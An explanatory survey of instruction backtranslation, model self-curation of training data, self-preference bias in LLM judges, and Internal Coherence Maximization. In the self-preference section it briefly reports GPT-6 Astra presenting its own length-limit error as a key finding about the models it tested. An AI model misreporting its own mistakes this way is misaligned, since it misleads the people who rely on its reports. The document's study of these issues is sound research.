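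The web text came from ClueWeb, a large collection of web pages. Li and colleagues split each page at its headings, so that each piece contained the text under one heading, including any subsections. They kept pieces of 600 to 3,000 characters and removed those with repeated sentences or with headings that suggested menus or advertising. They then sampled 502,133 of the remaining pieces, and the backward model wrote an instruction for each.

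One piece, from a page about diamonds, says the old European cut was the favorite for engagement rings in the Art Deco era. It then describes the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts under separate headings. The backward model generated the instruction "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era." The piece answers that request fairly well, but its entry on the emerald cut doesn't mention Art Deco and says the cut was standardized in the 1940s.

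Another piece was an advertisement for Inclusive Sports Coaching. The backward model generated an instruction from a business owner who wanted materials to give to parents and asked what to include. This is a clever way to turn an advertisement into an answer, but the instruction doesn't quite match the page, because the owner asked for recommendations and the page contains finished marketing text.

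### Two rounds of training

Not every pair was this good, so Li and colleagues used the forward model to rate them all and kept the best. They trained LLaMA on the selected pairs and the seed data, used the improved model to rate all the pairs again, and trained the final model on the new selection. The last round used 41,821 web examples, about 8% of the total. The instructions stayed the same throughout, so the second round could improve only the choice of examples.

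Li and colleagues also tagged each training example by source, much as translation researchers had tagged machine-made sentences. They added "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." to seed examples and "Answer with knowledge from web search." to web examples. A model trained with these tags won 66.5% of comparisons when its prompt contained both sentences, although no training example had combined them. It won 62.7% with the assistant sentence alone or with neither. A model trained without tags won 60.0%. Each figure has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could account for some of the differences.

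Humpback's web tag marks human-written responses, unlike the tag in tagged backtranslation. Including it may have led the model to add the kind of detail found on web pages.

### Results on AlpacaEval

Li and colleagues compared Humpback with models trained on human data, on data from stronger models, or with RLHF:

| Model | Parameters | Main source of training data | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
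|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA | 65 billion | 1,000 hand-picked examples | 62.70% |
| Guanaco | 65 billion | 9,000 Open Assistant examples | 71.80% |
| Humpback | 65 billion | 3,200 Open Assistant examples and web text | 83.71% |
| Humpback, built on Llama 2 | 70 billion | The same | 87.94% |
| Vicuna | 33 billion | Conversations with OpenAI's models | 88.99% |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 70 billion | Human demonstrations and preference labels | 92.66% |

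The comparison with Guanaco is the most informative, since both models started from LLaMA and were trained on Open Assistant data. Humpback used about a third as many human examples and scored 12 points higher. LLaMA-2-Chat scored nearly 5 points higher than the Llama 2 version of Humpback, but it used more than a million human annotations. Vicuna also scored slightly higher, with half as many parameters.

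Li and colleagues also had human raters compare Humpback with other assistants. They chose 29 raters from 1,000 applicants by testing how well the applicants agreed with the researchers. The raters preferred Humpback to LIMA, Guanaco, text-davinci-003 and an early version of Claude, although Claude scored higher than Humpback on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of 88.39%.

Training on web text doesn't seem to have taught the model many new facts. On MMLU, without examples in the prompt, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 54.8% and Humpback scored 59.0%. The original LLaMA scored 63.4% with five examples, so it already had knowledge it couldn't readily use without them.

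### How much more data helps

To measure the value of additional data, Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on different amounts of data from each of several sources, from 100 examples up to 51,200. They then fitted the results to

$$w = \alpha \log N + C,$$

where $w$ is the win rate against text-davinci-003, in percentage points, and $N$ is the number of examples. The constant $C$ sets the overall level. The coefficient $\alpha$ measures how quickly the win rate rises as the dataset grows.

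| Training data | Source | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | Open Assistant and web text | 6.95 |
| WizardLM | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 5.69 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-4 | 5.40 |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 4.53 |
| Open Assistant | People | 4.43 |
| LIMA | People and question-and-answer websites | 2.86 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 1.99 |
| FLAN v2 | Existing language-processing datasets | 0.22 |

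Because of the logarithm, each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points, so going from 1,000 examples to 10,000 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000. For Humpback, a tenfold increase would add 6.95 points if the logarithm is base 10, or about 16 if it is natural. Li and colleagues don't specify the base.

The comparison between datasets doesn't depend on the base of the logarithm. Under this formula, matching the gain from ten times as much Humpback data would take about 37 times as much Open Assistant data, since $10^{6.95/4.43} \approx 37$. It would take about 3,100 times as much Alpaca data, so adding more of it was close to useless. A dataset with a high $\alpha$ can still give poor results in small amounts, because $C$ can differ between datasets. The formula must also fail eventually, since a win rate can't exceed 100%.

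Humpback's smallest and largest models were both still improving at 40,000 web examples. At least for data of this kind, this is evidence against LIMA's proposal that a few thousand good examples are enough to turn a base model into an assistant.

### Why the seed data still mattered

Humpback's coefficient appears to describe web and seed data together. Training on both improved the model much more than training on either alone. When Li and colleagues trained on web pairs without selecting the best ones, more data brought no improvement and sometimes made the model worse. With selection, the model improved as the dataset grew, but it did no better than a model trained on the human-written seed data.

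Li and colleagues think the two sources supply different things. The seed responses are written as an assistant would write, while the web pages cover more subjects. Results on individual prompts fit this explanation. On 41 of 251 test prompts, Humpback beat text-davinci-003 and the model trained only on seed data did not. Thirty of those prompts asked for information or advice, which web pages have plenty of, and only three required reasoning.

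One of the paper's examples of better reasoning is doubtful. The task is to find the average speed of a jogger who runs two laps of a 3-mile course, in 20 and 25 minutes. The seed model left out the second lap and answered 4 miles per hour. Humpback correctly divided 6 miles by 45 minutes but then gave the answer as 13.33 miles per hour instead of 8.

Humpback also failed on requests for unusual formats. It could not draw a cat in ASCII art or write a sentence of praise in which every word began with Y. Li and colleagues suggest adding more web text or sampling rare kinds of text more often. Their data preparation may also have contributed, because its 600-character minimum excludes one-sentence answers.

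### LongForm

*LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, 2023) had introduced a similar method four months earlier. It used text-davinci-003 to write the instructions instead of training a backward model. Each prompt presented a passage as the output of an unknown instruction X and included the question "What kind of instruction could this be the answer to?" Half of the prompts were for formal instructions, 30% for informal chat messages and 20% for search queries.

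This method needs no seed examples, but it is a form of distillation. Köksal and colleagues used it on 10,000 web texts and 5,000 Wikipedia articles. They added 12,739 examples from sources such as Stack Exchange and WikiHow, for a total of 27,739.

They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this dataset and compared it with the same model trained on Alpaca's data. Both models had to write recipes, stories and long answers to questions. On METEOR, which measures similarity to a human-written reference, LongForm's model averaged 19.7 and Alpaca's 14.6.

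Li and colleagues, by contrast, got poor results from unfiltered web pairs. The difference may come from how LongForm chose its texts. Köksal and colleagues used only web pages with at least three upvotes on Reddit, then grouped them by subject and took one from each group. A stronger model also wrote LongForm's instructions. The two teams also measured different things, since METEOR measures similarity to a reference, while AlpacaEval's judge picks the better answer.

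Crowdworkers found 97 of 100 LongForm instructions relevant to their texts. Köksal and colleagues contrast this with Self-Instruct, where every part was valid in only 54% of examples. But wrong answers lowered the Self-Instruct figure, whereas the LongForm crowdworkers were not asked whether the text was a good response. In one LongForm example, a blogger writes about dipping pizza rolls in ranch dressing and expects to die before 30 from a heart attack or mouth burns. The instruction, "Describe your favorite snack food," is clearly relevant, but an assistant trained on this example learns to claim a favorite snack. LongForm's models also sometimes gave long answers to simple questions, which Köksal and colleagues traced to the detail in texts such as news articles.

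### Rewriting the web text

These problems concern the assumption that unedited web text can serve as a good answer. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2024), by a team that included three of Humpback's developers, tested rewriting the text. After the backward model had written an instruction for a web text, LLaMA-2-Chat-70B rewrote the text into a better response. The team used the same number of seed examples from Open Assistant as Humpback, but took its web texts from Dolma, an open collection, instead of ClueWeb, which requires paid access and covers only popular pages.

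| Data used to train Llama-2-70B | Pairs | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback's data | 41,800 | 88.18% |
| Dolma text, selected | 51,200 | 87.42% |
| Dolma text, rewritten | 51,200 | 90.52% |
| Dolma text, selected and rewritten | 51,200 | 91.74% |

Rewriting helped more than selection did. To test whether this was only because LLaMA-2-Chat supplied its own knowledge, Nguyen and colleagues also had it answer 25,600 of the instructions without the web text. Training on those answers gave a win rate of 87.58%, compared with 90.22% for rewritten answers to the same instructions, so the web text contributed something that LLaMA-2-Chat did not provide alone.

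Still, this method depends more on human supervision than Humpback does, because LLaMA-2-Chat, which does the rewriting, learned from extensive human feedback. When Nguyen and colleagues instead used the model trained only on seed data, the results were worse.

They also tested the instructions separately by having LLaMA-2-Chat answer 12,800 instructions from each of several datasets and training a small model on each set of answers. Instructions written for web text worked better than those from Self-Instruct or Alpaca. Requests that people had sent to ChatGPT worked better still, even after the researchers excluded the longest ones. The requests a backward model infers may be plausible, but they apparently lack some of what makes real requests useful for training.

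### Checking that an instruction fits its text

A backward model can write an instruction that suits a text's general subject but leaves out most of what the text says. To check for this, Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) in *HSS-Synth* have a model answer the generated instruction without seeing the source text, and a judge then compares the answer with the text. The instruction and text pass as a pair if the answer has the same main content as the text and the instruction includes the essential information. *BridgeAlign* (2026) uses a similar check to build preference data.

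Peng and colleagues applied this to texts in the humanities and social sciences. Their instructions specify the subject, genre, length and main points of the text, along with a persona for the user. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on about 230,000 examples and averaged its scores on 16 benchmarks:

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.73 |
| LongForm's method, with the source texts as answers | 37.57 |
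| Detailed instructions, answered by a model | 51.26 |
| The same, with the check | 55.22 |
| The same, with the source text available during answering | 57.84 |

The check added about 4 points, much of it from tests on long documents. It probably also favors detailed requests over short, open ones, because an instruction passes more easily if it spells out what the text contains.

Using the source texts directly as answers made the model much worse than it had been without training. Peng and colleagues concluded that such texts work better as a source of facts than as responses. This is evidence against Humpback's assumption about web text, but it doesn't test Humpback directly, because Humpback kept only 8% of its pairs and also trained on human-written answers.

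*From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) departs further from the original idea. Its method uses a web document to generate a person who might be interested in it and a reason for that person to ask for help. One example, generated from a medical abstract about genetic tests for thyroid samples, was a researcher who wanted to design a diagnostic tool. The resulting request goes well beyond the abstract, so the document no longer has to contain the answer.

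Zhu and colleagues made a million instructions in this way and trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 on them. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which has a much stronger reference model, the trained model had a win rate of 19.15%, against 10.12% for the 70-billion-parameter Humpback. Correcting for response length narrowed the gap, with win rates of 18.87% and 16.25%. The newer base model probably accounts for part of the difference.

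### Cycle-Instruct

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, removed the seed examples without bringing in a stronger model to write the instructions. Their method resembles unsupervised translation, with questions and answers in place of two languages. It first splits a collection of text into paragraphs. Any paragraph with a question mark counts as a question, and every other paragraph counts as an answer. A model tidies up both kinds, and two copies of a base model then train each other:

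1. The answer generator writes an answer $\hat a$ to each real question $q$.
2. The question generator learns to recover $q$ from $\hat a$, by minimizing $-\log p(q \mid \hat a)$.
3. The question generator writes a question $\hat q$ for each real answer $a$.
4. The answer generator learns to recover $a$ from $\hat q$, by minimizing $-\log p(a \mid \hat q)$.

The cycle can then repeat. As in backtranslation, the machine-made text is always the input, and the target comes from the original collection. At the end, Shen and colleagues have one generator reconstruct the original question or answer in each pair, and they discard the 5% of pairs with the poorest reconstructions.

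They tried this with Llama-3.1-8B on several collections, and compared it with backtranslation from seed sets that contained 5% to 20% of the pairs. The scores below are averages over four tests of knowledge and reasoning:

| Text | No training | Best result with seed data | Cycle-Instruct | Training on complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiHow articles | 47.1 | 49.6 | 51.1 | 51.0 |
| Open Assistant conversations | 47.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
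| Dolly | 47.1 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | 47.1 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |

Cycle-Instruct beat the seed-based method in every comparison, but the conditions favored it. Dolly and Alpaca-GPT4 are existing instruction datasets whose pairs the researchers split up, so people (for Dolly) or text-davinci-003 (for Alpaca-GPT4) had already written the questions as instructions. The WikiHow articles are the closest to ordinary web text. For those articles and the Open Assistant conversations, GPT-4o mini supplied the missing halves of the "complete pairs," so Cycle-Instruct matched training on another model's labels rather than human ones.

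The question-mark rule is also crude. Only 5,178 of the 40,000 WikiHow fragments contained a question, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can fail on stories or explanatory text without questions. Many real requests, such as "Write a poem about the sea," have no question mark.

### FineInstructions

*FineInstructions* starts with queries people have written, whereas a backward model has to predict what they might ask. The queries, about 21.5 million in total, come from sources such as Stack Exchange, Reddit, search engines and conversations with chatbots. After filtering, a small model replaces the specific details in each query with labeled blanks. One of the resulting 18 million templates is "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?"

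Next, a search model finds templates that suit each document by comparing the document with descriptions of the kinds of text that could answer each template. It uses the whole document and five places within it, so one long page can match several requests. Another small model fills in the template's blanks and copies an answer from the document. At least 80% of the answer must come directly from the document, though the model can add a few words to connect it to the question. A judge model then removes poor question-answer pairs.

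Copying answers from a document limits made-up content but also preserves the document's faults. In one example, the source is an argument in an online diabetes group about how often to floss. A template about medical conditions becomes a question about the effects of diabetes, and the answer repeats a participant's misspelled claim that diabetes is "often accompied by severe periodontal disease."

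This process produced more than a billion pairs. To test them, *FineInstructions* trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on about 300 billion tokens of either the original documents or pairs made from them. The model trained on pairs scored 33.0% on MixEval, a mixture of existing benchmarks, compared with 24.0% for the model trained on documents. A judge preferred the answers of the model trained on pairs on 63.6% of AlpacaEval prompts. At 7 billion parameters, the MixEval scores were 42.6% for pairs and 33.0% for documents.

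The comparison leaves out the usual approach of pretraining on documents and then instruction tuning. The model trained on documents received no instruction tuning before the tests, so some of its disadvantage may reflect unfamiliarity with answering requests, which a few thousand examples could largely fix. But *FineInstructions* also beat other methods that turn documents into questions and answers, and those models had at least seen the format.

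This method uses much more human input than Humpback, in the form of millions of queries that people wrote for other purposes. It also relies on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an already post-trained assistant, to create examples for the smaller models that process the documents. The range of tasks still depends on what the web contains. About half of the instructions came from templates based on search-engine questions, and only 0.58% involved mathematics. The 1.8-billion-parameter model solved 1.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and none from a harder set.

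## Self-curation: letting the model select its own training examples

Li and colleagues had the forward model choose which of Humpback's 502,133 web pairs to train on, because having people check them all would have defeated the purpose of minimizing human supervision. They call this self-curation. The model's scores play the same role as confidence in older self-training.

### The five-point scale

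The grading prompt contains one instruction and one candidate answer. It asks whether the answer is a good example of how an AI assistant should respond. The model writes a short explanation and then gives a score:

| Score | Kind of answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Incomplete, vague or off-topic, or containing advertising, menu text or someone's personal experience |
| 2 | Covers most of the request but doesn't address it directly, such as a general method instead of a solution |
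| 3 | Complete and helpful, but reads like a blog post or web page |
| 4 | Complete, well organized and written from an assistant's perspective, with minor room for improvement |
| 5 | Perfect: focused, expert and easy to follow |

This scale mixes quality with tone. An accurate, complete blog post can score no higher than 3, which was below the cutoff for Humpback's training data. Since people wrote the web pages for other purposes, a 4 or 5 in practice means the text could pass for an assistant's answer. The prompt also includes no instruction to check facts, so a confident, well-organized page with errors could score well.

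Grading each pair separately avoids the position bias that affects judges when they compare two responses. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes position bias as among the most studied biases.

Li and colleagues tried two cutoffs, at least 4 and at least 4.5:

| Data | Examples | Average instruction (characters) | Average response (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
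| All web pairs | 502,133 | 352 | 1,722 |
| Score of at least 4 | 195,043 | 206 | 1,985 |
| Score of at least 4.5 | 41,821 | 115 | 1,663 |
| Human-written seed data | 3,200 | 148 | 1,072 |

The model strongly favored pairs with short instructions, perhaps because a long generated instruction has more details that the web text might not address. It did not favor short responses in the same way, and those that passed the looser cutoff were longer than average.

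When Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on growing amounts of data from each of the three web sets, the win rate rose only with the high-scoring data.

### How many good examples the model found

One of the researchers labeled 250 pairs as high or low quality, and 50 of them (20%) were high quality. The team then measured how well different models picked out the high-quality pairs. Precision is the share of selected pairs that are high quality, and recall is the share of high-quality pairs that the model selects. Dividing the number of high-quality pairs found by the precision gives the total number selected. The first model was trained only on seed data, and the second was also trained on examples the first model selected.

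| Selector | Precision | Recall | Good pairs found, out of 50 | Pairs selected | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.44 | 0.09 | 4 or 5 | About 10 | 35.71% ± 3.02 |
| Second model | 0.52 | 0.44 | 22 | About 42 | 37.70% ± 3.06 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 46 | About 52 | 41.04% ± 3.11 |

For the last column, Li and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 100 examples chosen by each selector and compared it with text-davinci-003. The figures after the ± signs are standard errors.

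The first model missed about 45 of the 50 good pairs, and more than half of the pairs it selected were bad. But only 20% of randomly chosen pairs would have been good, and the model's selections had more than twice that share. Low recall also matters less when there are many candidates. If 20% of all the web pairs were good, there would be about 100,000 good ones, and finding 9% of them would yield 9,000.

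The bad pairs that remain may also be less harmful than the ones the model rejects. The lowest score is for advertisements, menus and personal stories, which would teach an assistant the wrong *form* of response. Self-Instruct's results suggest that a model can still learn from data with many wrong answers if the form is right. A pair the researcher rejected as incomplete could still look like a request followed by a reply.

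If the second model's precision held for the whole web collection, about 20,000 of the 41,821 examples in Humpback's final training set would have failed the researcher's check. This estimate is rough. The second model selected 17% of the labeled pairs but only 8% of the full collection, so the labeled pairs were probably not a random sample.

The win rates are too noisy to support Li and colleagues' view that rising win rates explain the success of their second round. The second model's selections raised the win rate by 1.99 points, while the standard error of the difference is about 4.3 points if the two results are independent. The reported errors imply a test of about 250 prompts, so the gain is roughly five extra wins. Even GPT-4's lead of 5.33 points over the first model is only about 1.2 standard errors. The models presumably answered the same prompts, which could make the true uncertainty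 somewhat smaller.

The improvement in recall, from 4 or 5 good pairs to 22, is much too large to be noise. However, the test with 100 training examples could hardly have shown the benefit of better recall. Every selector supplied the same number of examples, so only their quality could affect the result, and precision had barely changed. Better recall helps when a developer needs tens of thousands of examples, as in Humpback's final stage.

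GPT-4 also judged the win rates, so some of its advantage as a selector may come from choosing examples that match its own preferences as a judge.

### A reproduction that got worse

An independent project tried to reproduce Humpback with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and published its code. Its first model, trained on 3,200 seed examples, won 32.30% of comparisons with text-davinci-003. After the first round of self-curation, the win rate fell to 23.35%. The standard errors were 1.65 and 1.49 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

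The first model could not use the grading scale reliably. The prompt requires a score at the end of the response, but the program that collected the scores found none for 217,203 of 482,963 pairs. It also recorded numbers such as 237 and 10,502 as scores. Under a stricter rule for recognizing a score, two-thirds of the pairs (322,324) had none. The project kept 15,521 pairs that scored 5 under the stricter rule, compared with 21,301 under the looser one.

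The setup differed from the original in several ways:

| | Li and colleagues' small-model tests | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters |
| Web text | ClueWeb | RefinedWeb, a free alternative |
| Judge of win rates | GPT-4 | ChatGPT |
| Training steps | 1,200 for 25,600 examples | 500 for the seed model, and apparently the same for the next |

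Because the judges differ, the win rates can't be compared with the original ones, but this probably doesn't explain the drop, since ChatGPT judged both of the project's models. Training time is a more likely cause. At 32 examples per step, 500 steps cover 16,000 examples, which is less than one pass through the selected pairs and seed data combined. The seed model went through its 3,200 examples five times. The project's list of things to try next includes longer training.

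The average response length also rose from 548 to 1,522 characters, close to that of the selected web texts, so the model had apparently learned to write at web-page length without becoming more helpful. The project team suspected problems with both the backward model's instructions and the seed model's grading. One failed attempt doesn't refute Humpback, whose main results came from much larger models, but it suggests that a small model trained on a few thousand ordinary conversations may not be able to grade, a skill those conversations seldom demonstrate.

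### Simple rules, stronger judges and self-rewarding models

Filtering data with fixed rules takes the least compute. Humpback's web pairs had all passed some of these rules, yet training on them without further selection failed. Although a rule can detect a menu, it can't determine whether a paragraph answers a request. Grading with a model takes more compute. In the reproduction, it took nearly 34 hours on eight A100 processors, about five times as long as generating the instructions.

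In Cycle-Instruct, Shen and colleagues filtered the data without a grading prompt by discarding the 5% of pairs that their models reconstructed worst. This raised the average test score from 53.24 to 54.17 on Alpaca-GPT4 data but barely changed it on Dolly (51.07 to 51.00). Both datasets came from existing instruction collections, so they may have contained few bad pairs to remove.

A stronger model can also do the grading. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to score Alpaca's 52,000 examples out of 5 and kept the roughly 9,000 that scored at least 4.5. Models trained on this subset beat those trained on the full set, as judged by GPT-4. As Li and colleagues point out, AlpaGasus filters responses that a model wrote, while Humpback filters human-written text. AlpaGasus also relies on the judgment of a model already trained on human feedback, so it is a form of distillation.

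*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), from Meta and New York University, extends self-curation to responses the model writes itself. The researchers started with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 3,200 Open Assistant examples, as Humpback did, but added examples of how to grade responses, based on human rankings. The trained model wrote several responses to each new prompt and scored them out of 5. The researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and trained the model on these preference pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. They repeated the process with the improved model.

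The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 9.94% before the first round of preference training to 15.38% after it and 20.44% after the second. Average response length also rose, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. Model judges tend to rate longer answers higher, so the gain in quality may be smaller than the gain in win rate.

Yuan and colleagues also tested Humpback's grading prompt. A model trained only on the seed conversations agreed with human rankings on 26.6% of pairs when it used that prompt, and on 65.1% when it used a new prompt that awarded a point for each of five qualities. Guessing would give 50%, so the low figure probably reflects many tied scores. The wording of the scale may therefore explain some of the first Humpback model's poor recall.

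### Models that favor their own output

Model judges tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models, a bias called self-preference. Humpback is less exposed to it than most methods, because people wrote the responses it grades. The risk is greater when a model grades its own responses, as in Self-Rewarding Language Models, or checks tasks it has written, as in SIGMA.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a model that gives its own answers the highest scores may simply have written the best answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude-v2 and GPT-3.5-turbo appeared to score their own work higher, but argues that such a pattern can't establish bias without an independent measure of quality, such as human scores. To account for response quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a "gold" judgment of a model's response from the score the model gives it. A positive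 difference indicates self-preference.

The bias remains when the answers are held fixed in this way. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how eight models ranked their own answers to medical questions with how outside models ranked the same answers. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the outside models did, including models whose answers rarely came first. The bias varies in size and can even reverse. On the Arena Hard benchmark, *UDA* (2025) found that models rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did.

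According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues found across 20 models that greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and could make it worse. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published tests of six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of its benchmark index. If such a model also favored its own output, it would be a poor filter for a mixture of human- and machine-written examples, since it could discard the better ones.

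Self-grading might miss a mistake like one from an earlier round of the same tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. Astra then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. It probably didn't understand the mistake well enough to filter out the report, or it wouldn't have written it.

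A comment on the forum post *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* offers a simple explanation for this kind of failure. A judge grades an answer by, in effect, answering the question itself and comparing the results. Two copies of one model are more likely to give the same answer, right or wrong, so each tends to approve of the other's. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses two other possibilities. Models may prefer text that seems familiar, or they may both write in and reward a style they consider good. Humpback's prompt could encourage this kind of style preference even for human-written text, because it gives the highest scores to pages that sound like an assistant.

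### Possible remedies

Hiding the models' names from judges does little to reduce their bias toward their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the bias was about 8% smaller when judges knew who had written each answer. *UDA* likewise found that large models favored themselves less when they saw the real names, though small models favored themselves more. Changing the grading instructions may not help much either. When *The Judge Is Not Impartial* removed the ranking criteria, seven of the eight judges still preferred their own answers.

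*Beyond the Surface* identifies two factors that can reduce the bias: the style of the responses and the judge's post-training data. Rewriting all the candidates in one style before grading might therefore help, although it wouldn't remove errors that the writer and judge share.

Using a different model as the judge addresses shared errors more directly, but the two models need to be different enough. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. When one model built on Qwen judged another, it showed a preference for that model in nine of the 12 pairings. Using a stronger outside judge, as AlpaGasus did with ChatGPT, brings back the dependence on another developer's human feedback.

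Developers can also check a model's selections against a small set of human labels, to catch a weak grader before its choices become training data. Li and colleagues needed only 250 labels to discover that their first model was missing nine in ten good examples. Collecting a few hundred labels takes much less work than collecting the thousands needed to train a reward model.

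## Internal Coherence Maximization: an assistant trained without preference labels

Wen and colleagues posted their paper on Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) in June 2025 and have since revised it. ICM has a model label a whole dataset and searches for the set of labels that fit together best, whereas Humpback's model graded each web pair separately. In the largest experiment, ICM labeled 5,000 pairs of responses without any human preference labels. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained with those labels did about as well, on average, as an otherwise identical one trained on Anthropic's human labels.

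### Scoring a set of labels

Each item in the dataset is a claim that the model has to label true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful, harmless and honest than response B." For a dataset $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\, P(D) - I(D).$$

The first part, mutual predictability, is

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big).$$

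To calculate one term of this sum, the researchers put all the other claims and their labels in a base model's prompt as examples and read off the probability that the model assigns to the label of the remaining claim. The total is high if the model assigns a high probability to each label given the other labeled claims. The second part, $I(D)$, counts pairs of labels that contradict each other. The weight $\alpha$ is usually 50.

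Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements about honesty and about hacking unit tests, which means making a program pass its automatic checks without doing its job. A simplified version of the example is:

1. An assistant that lies is better than one that tells the truth.
2. An assistant that tells the truth is better than one that lies.
3. An assistant that hacks unit tests is better than one that writes working code.
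4. An assistant that writes working code is better than one that hacks unit tests.

The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | $\alpha P$ | Contradictions | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.9 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.2 | −321.9 | 0 | −321.9 |
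| True, False, True, False | 0.7 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.8 | −44.6 | 2 | −46.6 |

The first row scores highest, although nobody told the model that honesty is good. In the model's training text, people who value honesty probably also tend to object to cheating. The third row has no contradictions either, so it scores lower only because the base model assigns its labels a lower probability.

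With $\alpha$ at 50, the penalty for a contradiction is small. If the model gave each label in the last row a probability of 0.95, which is plausible when every example in its prompt says "True," that row would have the highest score, −12.3. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly.

### The search

Four statements allow only 16 sets of labels, but 256 statements allow more than $10^{77}$, so ICM can't try them all. It builds up a good set step by step:

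1. Give random labels to a few claims.
2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the base model considers most likely in light of the others.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, try the consistent ways of labeling the two claims and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises $U$. If it lowers $U$ by an amount $d$, keep it with probability $e^{-d/T}$.

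The last rule comes from simulated annealing, a standard search technique. The "temperature" $T$ falls from 10 to 0.01 during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the start and almost none at the end. This can help the search escape bad early labels. When Wen and colleagues deliberately started one task with all labels wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

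Without the consistency rule, the search on preference data almost always ended with the same label on every claim. On questions about common misconceptions, removing the rule seldom had this effect and made the results only moderately worse.

### Results on existing benchmarks

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 base models on labels from ICM and compared these models with ones trained on other labels. The tasks were to check solutions to grade-school math problems (GSM8K), judge answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choose the better of two responses (Alpaca), and guess which of two blog posts a man wrote.

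| Task | Base model, no examples | True or human labels | ICM labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48% | 78.1% | 77.0% | 75.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 60% | 92.0% | 90.9% | 81.9% |
| Alpaca | 50% | 65.5% | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| Author's gender | About 65% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 77.0% |

On Alpaca, training on ICM's labels produced a slightly better model than training on human labels. The blog task is the most relevant to work that is too hard for annotators. Five people guessed the bloggers' genders, and training on their guesses gave much worse results than training on ICM's labels.

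The TruthfulQA result is less impressive than it looks because its consistency rule uses the true labels, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues pointed out in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (January 2026). The rule requires two answers to the same question to get the same label if both are true or both are false. For a question about the biggest European city that isn't a seat of government, London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg must all get the same label. If the model is sure that one of them is wrong, the rule makes it label the other three correctly too.

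The benchmark questions might also have been in Llama's pretraining data. Wen and colleagues reply that the base models scored close to chance without examples, that they changed the format of GSM8K and TruthfulQA, and that Llama does not have the known leakage problems of Qwen models. The first reply is weak because ICM is supposed to bring out knowledge that a plain prompt misses, which could include memorized answers. Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the original prompts ended with a stray space, which made Llama more likely to continue with a number than with "True" or "False." With their own prompts, the base model was about 75% accurate on the blog task.

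### Simpler methods and a failed replication

Shrivastava and colleagues also tested how much of ICM's success depends on its elaborate search by trying simpler methods. Putting randomly labeled examples in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between the base model and a model given true labels. On Alpaca, one randomly labeled example did about as well as many correct ones. As with Self-Instruct's flawed answers, examples can convey the task and its format even when their content is wrong.

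A better method was to reuse the model's predictions as examples for the next round of predictions and to enforce consistency after each round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap when used with prompting and 91% to 99% when used with fine-tuning. But the advantage of true labels grew with more data. When the researchers increased the training set from about 2,000 to about 30,000 examples, models trained on true labels gained about 10 percentage points. The simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing, and some fell to near chance. The researchers did not test ICM at that size.

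The team tried to reproduce ICM with the official code and settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required the true labels, and ICM is meant for cases where nobody has them. Other researchers told them about similar problems.

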